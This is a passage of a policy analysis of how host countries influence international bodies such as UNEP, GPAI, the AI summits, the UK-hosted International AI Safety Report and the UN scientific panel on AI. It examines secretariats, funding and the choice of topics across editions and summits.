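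American laboratories remained central to the assessments after the UN bodies took over formal responsibility. The WMO and UNEP now oversee the assessments, with NASA, NOAA and the European Commission as co-sponsors, and NOAA says one of its laboratories has had a leading role in preparing them since 1985. Other countries therefore accepted continued American leadership once the report no longer belonged to the United States alone. Britain has taken some of the same steps with the AI Safety Report, choosing a foreign chair and asking other countries to nominate advisers. But it has not shared formal ownership with a UN body, whereas Watson did so before his assessment was written.

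### UNEP: a host with little besides the address

The UN General Assembly created UNEP in December 1972, after a conference on the environment in Stockholm, and chose Nairobi as its headquarters. Kenya had campaigned hard to host it. Its foreign minister, Njoroge Mungai, set up a group of officials from several ministries to guide the bid, according to UNEP (2014). One dispute was over the cost of working in Nairobi, so a UN team inspected the city. The team concluded that Nairobi could house the staff, and India then withdrew its own bid, according to The Star's *Inside the diplomatic moves that brought UNEP to Nairobi* (2021). Kenya also gave 100 acres of land, according to the UN Office at Nairobi's web page *Infrastructure Investment and Expansion*.

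Kenya and other developing countries hoped that the headquarters would give them more influence in the UN, which until then had placed its major bodies in rich countries. Some observers suspected that the governments that agreed had a different motive. A commentary in International Associations (1973) asked whether the choice was a serious attempt to involve developing countries or a deliberate effort to isolate and weaken the programme.

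Kenya got little of the power that usually comes with hosting. The UN Secretary-General appoints UNEP's head, governments from every region set its programme of work, and most of its money comes from donors outside Kenya. If Kenya's priorities had still come to dominate UNEP's work, that would suggest that location alone gives a host strong influence.

They do not seem to have done so. In *The Catalytic Conscience*, Bauer (2007) drew on five weeks of research at the headquarters and found a staff preoccupied with the divide between rich and poor countries. Rich countries wanted environmental protection, while poor ones feared it would hold back their development. The staff adopted the slogan "environment for development" and promoted subjects that both sides liked, such as cleaner vehicle fuels and the survival of great apes. They put aside work on the "Asian Brown Cloud", a haze of pollution,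 when it proved unpopular.

UNEP's legal work in Africa offers a rough check on whether Kenya, its host, received special treatment. Bauer lists the environmental laws that UNEP's experts helped seven African countries develop between 1994 and 2000. Kenya had eight, fewer than Mozambique (15), Uganda (13), Burkina Faso (12) or Malawi (9). The figures show no obvious favouritism towards Kenya, although they do not account for how many laws each country needed.

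Donors had a clearer effect on the work. Managing many small earmarked funds took up staff time and made planning harder. Some people inside and outside the secretariat also worried that earmarked projects drew attention away from the programme that governments had jointly agreed.

### How much Nairobi held UNEP back

Scholars disagree about how far the location explains UNEP's difficulties. In *UNEP in Global Environmental Governance*, Ivanova (2010) attributes UNEP's mixed record to its design, leaders and location. In a later brief, Ivanova describes the practical problems of being in Nairobi. For decades, UNEP had difficulty communicating with New York, Geneva and the capitals of its main donors. Only about 40 per cent of UN members have diplomats in Nairobi. Many of the members without diplomats there are developing countries, which also face poor flight connections within Africa and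 restrictive immigration rules. The choice of Nairobi was meant to bring poorer countries closer to the UN, but many of them find UNEP hard to reach.

Manulak (2022), in *UNEP and the 1982 Nairobi Conference*, gives more weight to conditions outside the organisation. Governments met in Nairobi to review UNEP on its tenth anniversary, and UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, pressed for change. Manulak argues that governments had too little incentive at the time to reform it substantially. On this view, the conference would not have succeeded even if UNEP had been based in Geneva.

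The explanations are compatible, but location cannot account for changes in UNEP's influence while it stayed in Nairobi. While based there, Tolba worked closely with Watson and convened the meetings that led towards an ozone treaty. In the 1990s, UNEP lost much of its role in climate change and desertification when governments gave the new treaties their own secretariats. Bauer also found that UNEP's influence varied over time and between subjects, and attributed its successes mainly to its staff and how they worked.

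UNEP's location in Nairobi probably had a steadier effect on who could take part. That effect would matter less to a scientific assessment, whose authors can mostly work from their own universities, than to a body whose member governments need diplomats nearby.

Kenya did gain from hosting UNEP, whose presence Ivanova credits with helping the country become a leader on environmental causes and a regional centre for humanitarian work. But Kenya and its allies have not been able to use the headquarters to attract much other environmental diplomacy. In December 2025 governments considered a resolution inviting countries to place the secretariats of future environmental treaties in Nairobi. Down To Earth's *UN Environmental Assembly drops resolution on strengthening UNEP Nairobi headquarters* (2025) reports that the resolution had strong support from developing countries but disappeared from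 the agenda without explanation.

### The Global Partnership on AI: two hosts in charge of the experts

Canada and France wanted to create an AI equivalent of the IPCC, and originally called it the International Panel on AI. Both had strong AI research communities, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted France to have more influence in the world. The United States at first refused to join. It became a founding member in 2020, partly to shape the organisation and to build a coalition that would isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024).

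The panel was renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to secure American membership, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. The United States also backed placing GPAI's secretariat at the OECD in Paris and basing its work on principles that the OECD had already adopted. The United States therefore helped to decide GPAI's name, location and founding principles before its first project began, without being a host. This fits Stone's argument that a powerful state gains influence when it has an attractive alternative to cooperation, since GPAI would have been much weaker without the Americans.

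The hosts kept more control over the expert work. Canada paid for a centre in Montreal and France for one in Paris. These centres supported the working groups of outside experts, while the OECD's secretariat served the governments. According to GPAI's own guide, ministers set the direction, and a steering committee of five government and six non-government members wrote the work plans and set up the working groups. Brookings reported instead that the two centres organised and oversaw all the substantive work, and that other members felt the founders were in control.

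Both accounts could be accurate, because a committee that meets occasionally may approve a plan that full-time staff have largely prepared. But the rules do not show how often the centres' own ideas became projects or the committee rejected them.

The topics show no clear national influence. The groups worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, all of which interested many rich countries. In one project, the responsible AI group invited applications for help from teams that were struggling to expand their AI systems responsibly. Five teams from different regions completed a mentoring programme, according to the *2023 GPAI Summit project retrospective* by CEIMIA, the Montreal centre. The project gave practical assistance rather than reviewing research as the IPCC does.

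A dispute over GPAI's mission caused much of that change. Many experts thought they had joined to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that only governments should do that, and that GPAI should produce tools for putting policy into practice. Even the experts' annual reports did not represent the members' views, and the *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) carries a notice that it reflects the experts' personal opinions. Governments that had not chosen the work or endorsed the results had little reason to defend the organisation when money ran short.

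### Why GPAI merged with the OECD

Funding for the Global Partnership on AI had always been uncertain. The founders attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small or voluntary, and governments found it almost impossible to fund a centre that belonged to another government. Staff left often. The OECD's agreement to host the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a replacement failed. Members extended the agreement by six months while a group of interested countries, initially 18, looked for a lasting arrangement.

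GPAI's members had two options, according to the paper that proposed the merger (GPAI, 2024). They could keep the same structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or combine GPAI with the OECD's own AI work and keep the name. They chose to combine, which also made membership cheaper. Countries had been paying €54,000 a year towards the secretariat. Under the proposal, those that did not already contribute to the OECD's budget would pay €20,000.

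Brookings blames GPAI's failings on its structure, its budget and above all its confused mission. Its commentary strongly favours the OECD, so it may exaggerate those failings. But the members' paper suggests that they were concerned about who controlled GPAI. In it, they repeatedly promise that all countries will be on an "equal footing", and one member asked for this to be made even clearer. Still, GPAI had grown from 15 members to 29 in four years, so dissatisfaction with the hosts did not stop governments from joining.

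The merger changed what the national centres could do in GPAI's name. Under the new rules, OECD staff draft an outline with the experts, and all members can comment before approving the finished report by consensus. The centres, which now include one in Tokyo, can propose projects but have no vote. Their own countries still pay for them. To run a project outside the shared programme, a centre must use a separate brand, and members get three weeks to comment on the plan.

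When OECD (2024) announced the merger, it promised the centres an active role, and they now run practical work as "GPAI Associated Projects", according to OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. A host can still pay for the work it prefers, but readers can tell that work apart from what all the members have approved. The OECD's own staff, who have their own professional outlook, now draft the shared reports.

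As hosts of GPAI, Canada and France do not appear to have imposed eccentric topics, yet other members still regarded the work as belonging to those two countries. GPAI therefore illustrates the risk that other members won't feel the work is theirs, more than the risk of a biased agenda.

### How the AI summits changed with their hosts

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat. Each host pays for the meeting, staffs it with its own officials, chooses the themes and leads the drafting of a declaration. Hosting should therefore be most likely to matter here.

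| Summit | Official name | Place of safety among the host's main headings |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | All eight opening-day round tables were on frontier AI risks or responses to them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | One of five themes, as "trust in AI" |
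| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | One of seven working groups, as "safe and trusted AI" |

The headings overstate the decline somewhat. When a host adds themes, safety makes up a smaller share of the headings, even if the summit spends as much time on it as before. At the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, safety was one of three themes, but the best-known result was a set of safety commitments by 16 AI companies.

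The declarations changed in the same direction. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Seoul Declaration gives equal weight to safety, innovation and inclusivity. Only one of the Paris statement's six priorities mentions safety, alongside openness, inclusion, transparency and ethics. The others include access to AI, jobs and the environment. The New Delhi declaration is organised around development, with sections on skills, access to computing resources and economic growth.

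Some of the shift away from safety would probably have happened under any host. Governments became more interested in AI's economic benefits after 2023, and the United States changed its position sharply when Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. Vice-President JD Vance told the meeting that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Britain's emphasis was changing too, and within days of the summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The host and the date both changed with each summit, so it is unclear from the steady trend alone which was responsible.

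The particular subjects each host added are better evidence. A general turn towards opportunity does not explain why Paris gave a prominent place to culture and the public interest, or why New Delhi organised a working group on "democratising AI resources", meaning wider access to computing power, data and models. Those choices fit long-standing French and Indian concerns. Britain, the first host, declined to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security, so it evidently did not think the statement simply reflected a shared view.

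That refusal, which the United States joined for different reasons, also shows the limits of a summit host's power. France could choose the themes and lead the drafting, but it could not make other governments endorse the result. A year later, India secured the support of both countries that had refused, for a declaration with voluntary commitments.

### Evidence from the European Union's rotating presidency

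Governments volunteer to host summits, so the effect of hosting is hard to separate from the effect of the priorities they already had. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate laws, provides a cleaner test. Its presidency passes to a different country every six months in an order fixed years ahead, so a government cannot take the chair just because a subject it cares about has become urgent.

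Jonas Tallberg's *The agenda-shaping powers of the EU Council Presidency* (2003) argues that chairs have influence, though older research had often dismissed the job as a burden without power. Chairs can raise a new subject, as Finland did when it promoted closer EU cooperation with Russia and the Baltic region. More often they give extra time to some subjects already under discussion and less to others. They can also block a decision. During its 1999 presidency, for example, the German government was lobbied by Volkswagen and then held up a proposed law requiring carmakers to pay for recycling old vehicles.

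In *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (2017), Frank Häge compared how much time the Council's working groups spent meeting on different policy areas. He found that attention shifted as the presidency changed hands. Meeting time is a good measure of an agenda, though extra hours may not change the law.

A Council presidency is in some ways weaker than a summit host, because it inherits most of its business from earlier presidencies and the European Commission proposes the laws. A summit host inherits little and can rename the event. The EU findings therefore make it more plausible that the host caused much of the change in the summits' themes. They also give a reason to look for subjects that a host left out, which a comparison of published programmes will tend to miss.

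### From a summit's programme to an assessment's text

A summit host can make data centres or culture a main theme by putting it on the programme. Governments may object, but nobody has to cite research to justify the choice. An assessment's findings do have to cite research, so the summits provide very little evidence about whether a host could alter a finding, such as how likely an AI system is to help someone make a biological weapon.

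The summits are more informative about an assessment's subject, title and deadline, which someone has to choose much as a host chooses a summit programme. The ozone history suggests that a host can make those choices and still win acceptance if it shares ownership early. GPAI suggests that a host may fail to win acceptance if it does not.

A host's influence over a summit agenda ends when another country takes over, but its influence over an assessment can last longer because the assessment can keep its original mandate through several changes of host. France and India both changed the focus of the summits when they took over. By the time ministers met in New Delhi, safety was the subject of one of seven working groups, but the report launched at Bletchley still covered the risks of the most capable AI systems.

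## What changed between editions of the UK-hosted AI safety report

Although each AI summit had a different host, the same British institute housed the main part of the secretariat for all three editions of the AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio also chaired all three, yet the third edition covers far fewer risks than the first two. The institute had announced a year before the third edition appeared that it would concentrate on security, so the report's narrower scope may reflect the institute's change of focus.

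### The rules of February 2024

The principles and procedures that the UK government published on 1 February 2024 give the chair final authority over the report, but the secretariat does much of the preparatory work. Its staff help recruit the writers and work with each government to form the Expert Advisory Panel. They then convene the panel's meetings, collate its comments and coordinate the resulting edits. They also advise the chair "in all their duties" and on making the text suitable for policymakers.

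These tasks don't give the staff a vote, but when they turn comments from more than 30 people into a list of edits, they have to decide which comments make the same point and which need the chair's attention.

The panel meets at least twice for each report. If its members can't agree, the chair decides, and a member who still objects to the near-final draft can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't require the secretariat to publish the panel's other comments or explain how the writers dealt with them. Without those records, researchers can't repeat Crippa and Bayer's IPCC analysis for this report.

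Pouget and colleagues write that the UK set the rules unilaterally, while the UK government says that the chair and the panel agreed on them. Both may be right, if officials drafted the rules and the panel accepted them. The government announced the rules and the panel on the same day, which suggests that the panel had little time to change them.

The detailed procedures covered only the first two publications, and the government said it should review and update the rules before any others. By July 2025, when planning for the third edition was ending, the government had logged only one change on its website for the International AI Safety Report, to the list of panel members. The planners were therefore using either rules written for earlier editions or a revision that the government had not posted there.

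One of the 2024 principles was that reports should aim to be comprehensive about the risks of the AI systems they cover. The 2026 edition still covers general-purpose AI but leaves out several of its risks.

### Staff, ownership and money

The share of the secretariat based at Mila, in Montréal, has grown. The interim edition of May 2024 lists a "UK Government Secretariat" without naming its members, and one person at Mila, Benjamin Prud'homme. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report names eight people at the British institute and two at Mila. The 2026 edition names nine and five, so Mila's share rose from a fifth to more than a third. Only three of the nine people at the British institute had also worked on the previous edition.

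Bengio's nearest staff are at Mila and most of the others are across the Atlantic, so the British staff probably have less informal contact with him than an IPCC support unit has with the co-chair it works beside.

The British Crown holds the copyright to all three editions. It has released them under an open licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text, so the copyright gives Britain little control over how others use it. But it does make the report look British. Enquiries go to the UK science ministry, and even the short update of October 2025 has a number in that ministry's research series.

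Much less is known about the funding. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that Britain had provided "operational support" through the secretariat. The announcement of the third edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes the arrangement in almost the same words. Neither document includes a cost or identifies who pays the staff at Mila. If Canada or a charity pays them, Britain is not the report's only funder.

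### What the three editions cover

The table lists the risks that had their own section in each edition. The page counts are approximate because they are based on each section's starting page and the editions have different layouts.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content used to harm people | Yes | 5 pages | 5 pages, with crime added to the title |
| Manipulation of opinion | Yes | 5 pages | 7 pages |
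| Cyberattacks | Yes | 7 pages | 7 pages |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | 9 pages | 7 pages |
| Unreliable systems | Yes | 4 pages | 5 pages |
| Loss of control | Yes | 10 pages | 8 pages |
| Labour market | Yes | 9 pages | 5 pages |
| Bias | Yes | 8 pages | Dropped |
| Global AI divide | Yes | 4 pages | Dropped |
| Market concentration | Yes | 5 pages | Dropped |
| Environment | Yes | 11 pages | Dropped |
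| Privacy | Yes | 5 pages | Dropped |
| Copyright | Yes | 5 pages | Dropped |
| Human autonomy | No | No | 7 pages, added |

The second edition also gained a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the third, this section moved to the chapter on managing risks, beside a new section on making society more resilient.

The first two editions covered the same 13 risks, although a Conservative UK government oversaw the interim edition and a Labour one oversaw the January 2025 edition. The depth of coverage did change. In a closing note to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) asked for more on the divide between countries that benefit from AI and those that do not. He also promised more on the environment, which had taken up no more than two pages. It took up 11 pages in the next edition, more than loss of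 control or any other risk.

The edition published a year later dropped the environment section and five others, which together had filled 38 of the 87 pages on individual risks. The seven remaining topics shrank slightly, from 49 pages to 44, and the main text became about a third shorter. Cyberattacks and weapons rose from 18 to 27 per cent of the pages on individual risks because the report cut other sections, not because it said more about security.

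Bengio and colleagues say the 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks", which "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They acknowledge in a footnote that this makes it narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered, for example, bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They do not mention the global AI divide or market concentration in the footnote, although these may matter most to countries without large AI companies.

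The definition does not settle which topics belong in the report. The report dropped copyright disputes and rising electricity use, even though both also come from training the most capable systems. It still covers AI-generated scams and sexual images, which it describes as well-documented harms.

### Early reviewers and the Irish dissent

The host's own network is easiest to see in the list of outside reviewers. The five organisations thanked for commenting on the interim edition were all British, and one was the institute that housed the secretariat. Bengio explained that time was short and that he had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest. For the next edition, the secretariat recruited 19 civil society reviewers, five of them British, and 14 companies, including Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The secretariat seems to have asked British organisations first because it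 was short of time, and to have recruited more widely when it had longer.

Only one of the advisory panel's 32 members recorded a disagreement in the interim edition. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland found its tone too negative and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He thought this might make policymakers less likely to act on the report.

Seoighe also wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and to discuss regulation alongside technical fixes. He called the lack of material on human rights assessments a "significant omission". These assessments examine a system's effects on people's rights before anyone deploys it.

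Seoighe's request for wider coverage is more relevant to the agenda than his objection to the tone, because it shows that an official adviser asked for subjects the report had left out. Yet neither later edition has a section on human rights assessments, and the 2026 edition no longer has one on bias.

The other 31 members may have been satisfied, or they may have settled their objections in private. Seoighe remained on the panel, and neither of the later editions has a section for differing views, although the rules also allow them in footnotes.

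### The host turns to security

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would study how people could use AI to build chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

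How much the institute changed is disputed. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, covered both safety and security. According to eWeek, the institute's stated goal in 2023 was to explore all the risks, including social harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that had reviewed the AI Safety Report, said he was worried. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, says British policy on the subject took "a sharp turn".

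The secretariat's ministry still worked on bias, although the institute where the secretariat's staff were based did not. In a letter ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with it through a competition for fairer AI systems and work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are trustworthy.

In the same letter, Kyle defended the institute's new focus by citing the AI Safety Report's warning that danger may come from AI models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them. The report and its host may therefore have influenced each other.

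### Did the report follow its host?

The timing is consistent with the host having influenced the report. Bengio appointed two advisers for a planning phase that ran from February to July 2025, so planning began the same month the institute changed its name. Some of the changes in topics also fit. Bias disappeared from the report after the institute dropped the topic, and the section on fake content gained "criminal activity" in its title after the institute set up its crime team.

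The report's treatment of other topics fits poorly with the idea that the host steered it towards national security. Bias is the only one of the six dropped topics that the government named as outside the institute's new focus. Such a host would also have had little reason to keep a section on jobs, and even less to add one on human autonomy, which deals with people who rely too heavily on AI or turn to chatbots for companionship.

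The same host had also overseen two broad editions, so hosting by a British government institute does not in itself produce a narrow report. But the institute still described its own aims broadly when those editions came out. The report's scope therefore roughly matched its host's in both periods, and the host may still have influenced it.

Bengio's own views are another possible cause, and the decision was formally his. Yet he had asked for broader coverage in 2024. He also co-chairs the UN Panel, whose preliminary report covers environmental effects and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He does not seem to object to covering these subjects in an international assessment, though he may have thought they didn't belong in this one.

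Bengio chaired both editions, but only 13 of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition had been in the previous writing group. Those who left included Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy that AI training consumes, and Deborah Raji, known for research on bias in facial recognition. The newcomers included people from Apollo Research and Forethought, which both study risks from very advanced AI. A group like this would probably choose a narrower agenda. But if Bengio settled the scope before he appointed the writers, their interests did not cause that decision but followed from it.

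Bengio and colleagues also justify their focus by quoting the Bletchley Declaration on the particular risks of frontier AI. They acknowledge that the same declaration recognised fairness, privacy and human rights. The mandate had not changed since 2023, and the first two editions had covered all 13 risks under it, so it allowed Bengio to narrow the report but does not explain why he did so in 2025.

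His other stated reason was to complement the UN Panel. Governments had committed to a panel in September 2024, when they adopted the UN's Global Digital Compact, so this could have been a reason even though the General Assembly did not create the Panel until 26 August 2025, after the planning phase had ended.

The idea of dividing the work also predates the institute's change of name. In August 2024 Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN cover a wide range of AI issues while a separate body produced an annual report on the risks of advanced AI. They thought one process could not satisfy everyone, because countries that cared more about AI's economic benefits would resent a narrow report, while Britain and the United States might complain that a broad one diluted the discussion of risk. Two of those colleagues, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later helped write the 2026 edition.

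This explanation accounts well for the decision to narrow the report, but less well for the choice of topics. The UN Panel's preliminary report also covers the economy and human autonomy, so a strict division of labour would have removed the section on jobs and ruled out the one on autonomy. The timing also left a gap, because the UN appointed the Panel's members in the same month that the AI Safety Report dropped the six topics, and the Panel published nothing until July.

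The wish to complement the UN has the best support of the four explanations, because people outside the British government had proposed the same split six months before the institute changed course. The host's priorities may still have affected details, particularly the removal of bias as a topic and the new emphasis on crime. A simpler motive could also have contributed, since Bengio wanted a more accessible report and cutting whole sections is an easy way to shorten one.

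### The missing American nominee

The January 2025 edition lists 30 countries that nominated panel members, including the United States. The third edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists 29. The United States is the only country missing from the new list.

The United States broke with the International AI Safety Report late in the process. On 4 July 2025 the official panel list still included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. Bengio later said that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The American government has not explained whether it objected to the content or did not want to take part in an international report.

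US behaviour elsewhere makes the second reason plausible. The Trump administration had already stopped supporting the US-hosted IPCC unit. In March 2025 an American standards agency told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected them to have, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* The decision is therefore poor evidence that Washington distrusted a British host.

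American policy suggests another possible reason for dropping bias. The planners knew that the new administration disliked work on fairness, and they may have wanted to keep the United States, home to the leading AI companies, involved. There is no direct evidence that this was their motive, and if it was, the attempt failed. But the influence would have come from a powerful participant rather than the host, much as the United States affected the Global Partnership on AI without hosting it.

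### What Britain wants from the role

British politicians have been open about wanting to lead on AI safety. When the UK government launched the advisory panel in 2024, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that Britain would "continue to lead the global conversation". A British minister has contributed a foreword to every edition of the report. South Korea, France and India have each contributed one foreword, when they were about to host or co-host a summit.

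Contributing a foreword does not give a country control of the agenda. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that safety in poorer countries is closely tied to inclusion, and called for fair access to computing power and data. But that edition no longer had a section on the global AI divide, where the writers would most naturally have discussed these issues.

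The commercial side of British leadership has become more explicit. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the UK "a global leader in AI security research". The committee thought Britain could also lead the world in exporting AI assurance, and that this would bring economic growth and influence over how AI develops. It proposed an international convention on AI safety and invited evidence on how Britain could secure one during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

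The committee does not speak for the government, but ministers have similar ambitions. In a written answer on 27 November, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore promised to put AI "at the heart of our G20 Presidency" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Britain hopes to sell AI testing, so it gains if governments everywhere believe that advanced systems need to be tested. That gives it a reason to favour a report about frontier risks. But its diplomatic ambitions encourage it to stay impartial. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the prime minister's attempt to present Britain as an honest broker, which would suffer if other governments caught British officials slanting the report.

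Britain's wish to lead cannot explain why the report narrowed, because Britain had the same wish when the report was broad. The committee's hopes for exports cannot have influenced an edition that came out nine months earlier, unless officials already shared those hopes.

### Records that would settle it

The most useful document would be the earliest dated outline of the 2026 edition, with its drafter's name. If an outline from before 14 February 2025 already left out bias, the institute's new name and focus could hardly have caused the omission. The case for the host's influence would be strong if bias was in the outline until British staff advised against it. The same outline would show whether the chair, his advisers or the secretariat added human autonomy as a topic.

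Bengio writes that he narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation", so a record of whom he consulted and what they said would also help. If most of the panel's nominees asked for a focus on frontier risks, the narrower scope reflected their wishes as much as the host's. The record could show whether nominees from poorer countries asked to keep the global AI divide in the report and were overruled.

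The secretariat's suggestions for the writing group would show whether British staff proposed the newcomers and, if so, whether they did it before or after Bengio settled the scope. An agreement between the British government and Mila would show who pays for what and whether either party can set conditions.

Some of these records may be available under the Freedom of Information Act because the British staff work for a government department, although officials can withhold some kinds of advice. Researchers could also interview Mila's staff and the chair's advisers, who were all involved in the planning or close to it, as Hughes interviewed the people who ran the IPCC's support units.

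## The UN panel on AI, which has no national host

The UN Panel offers a rough comparison with the AI Safety Report because Yoshua Bengio helps lead both, while no single country houses the Panel's staff. The two bodies published within five months of each other, so they could draw on much of the same research. If British hosting explains why the AI Safety Report concentrates on the most advanced systems, the UN Panel should focus less on those systems.

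### A four-page resolution

The UN General Assembly founded the Panel with Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and are to write one report a year that informs policy without prescribing any. They can also write shorter thematic briefs on subjects they choose. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. UN employees cannot be members, and no more than two members can share an affiliation. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality.

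Governments have no formal power over the text of the panel's annual report. The co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views, and they present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the same resolution created. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the outline and summary of each report.

The resolution contains no rules of procedure, leaving open how the Panel picks its topics, who reviews its drafts and what happens when members disagree. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. An assembly of all the member governments sets the IPCC's rules, but the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both write and apply the Panel's rules.

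### Choosing the members

The UN invited applications between 25 September and 31 October 2025. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the telecommunications agency (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and eight members come from Africa.

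The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, although it forced a vote on a different text at the same meeting. In February 2026, it requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's members. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

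The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She objected to the UN dealing with AI at all, so no choice of office or staff within the UN would have met her objection. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to a state-owned bank.

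Other governments used the debate to say what they wanted from the panel's members. China asked them to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Britain urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Governments can therefore press for topics and methods without hosting the panel, though the members are free to ignore these requests.

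### How close governments should be

According to Oweke, negotiators disagreed mainly over the Panel's independence from governments. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide its administration and governance. They also wanted a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies.

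Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account. The public statements are consistent with it but much less specific. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the European Union's speaker said that the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The speaker for the developing countries stressed the full inclusion of those countries and said they had shown "considerable flexibility".

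Governments had divided in much the same way over UNEP in 1972, and the developing countries' reasoning about informal influence would apply to the UN Panel too. A government that can fund the work, lend staff or call a member it knows loses little influence under a rule that keeps all governments out of the formal process.

The richer countries largely got what they wanted, since no assembly of governments supervises the Panel. But governments kept the power to reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during the General Assembly's 82nd session, when they review the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

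### Where the secretariat sits

Accounts of who provides the secretariat seem to conflict. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the job to ODET, the UN's digital technology office, and wanted to draw on a working group of all the UN bodies that deal with AI. But *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critical commentary by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), places the secretariat inside ODET.

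UN documents largely reconcile the two. In the resolution, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to arrange support from across the UN system, including the working group, and does not name ODET. A draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in June had almost the same wording, so governments had reached this compromise at least two months before they adopted the text. The compromise left the practical arrangements to the Secretary-General. ODET and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, now coordinate the secretariat, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

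The fullest evidence is the staff list in the Preliminary Report of July 2026, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). It names 21 people:

| Employer | People | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ODET | 9, including Gill | Coordination, fundraising, logistics, communications |
| UN University | 3 | Editing and help with drafting |
| UNESCO | 3 | Rapporteurs |
| ITU | 2 | Rapporteurs |
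| UN human rights office | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN industrial development agency | 1 | Rapporteur |
| UN peace operations department | 1 | Rapporteur |

ODET therefore runs the secretariat but supplies fewer than half its people, and none of the three who help with drafting. Those three answer to the Panel for content and to the UN University for administrative matters. The Panel says it arranged this to protect its scientific independence. This should make it harder for Gill's office to dictate wording, although the drafters still have to follow the secretariat's timetable and share their work.

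Governments had wanted the UN to give only administrative and logistical help. The FAQ also allows "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", and the Panel would have found it hard to manage without some. Its members had about four months between their first meeting and publication. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. With so little time, they probably relied heavily on the people who turned their discussions into text.

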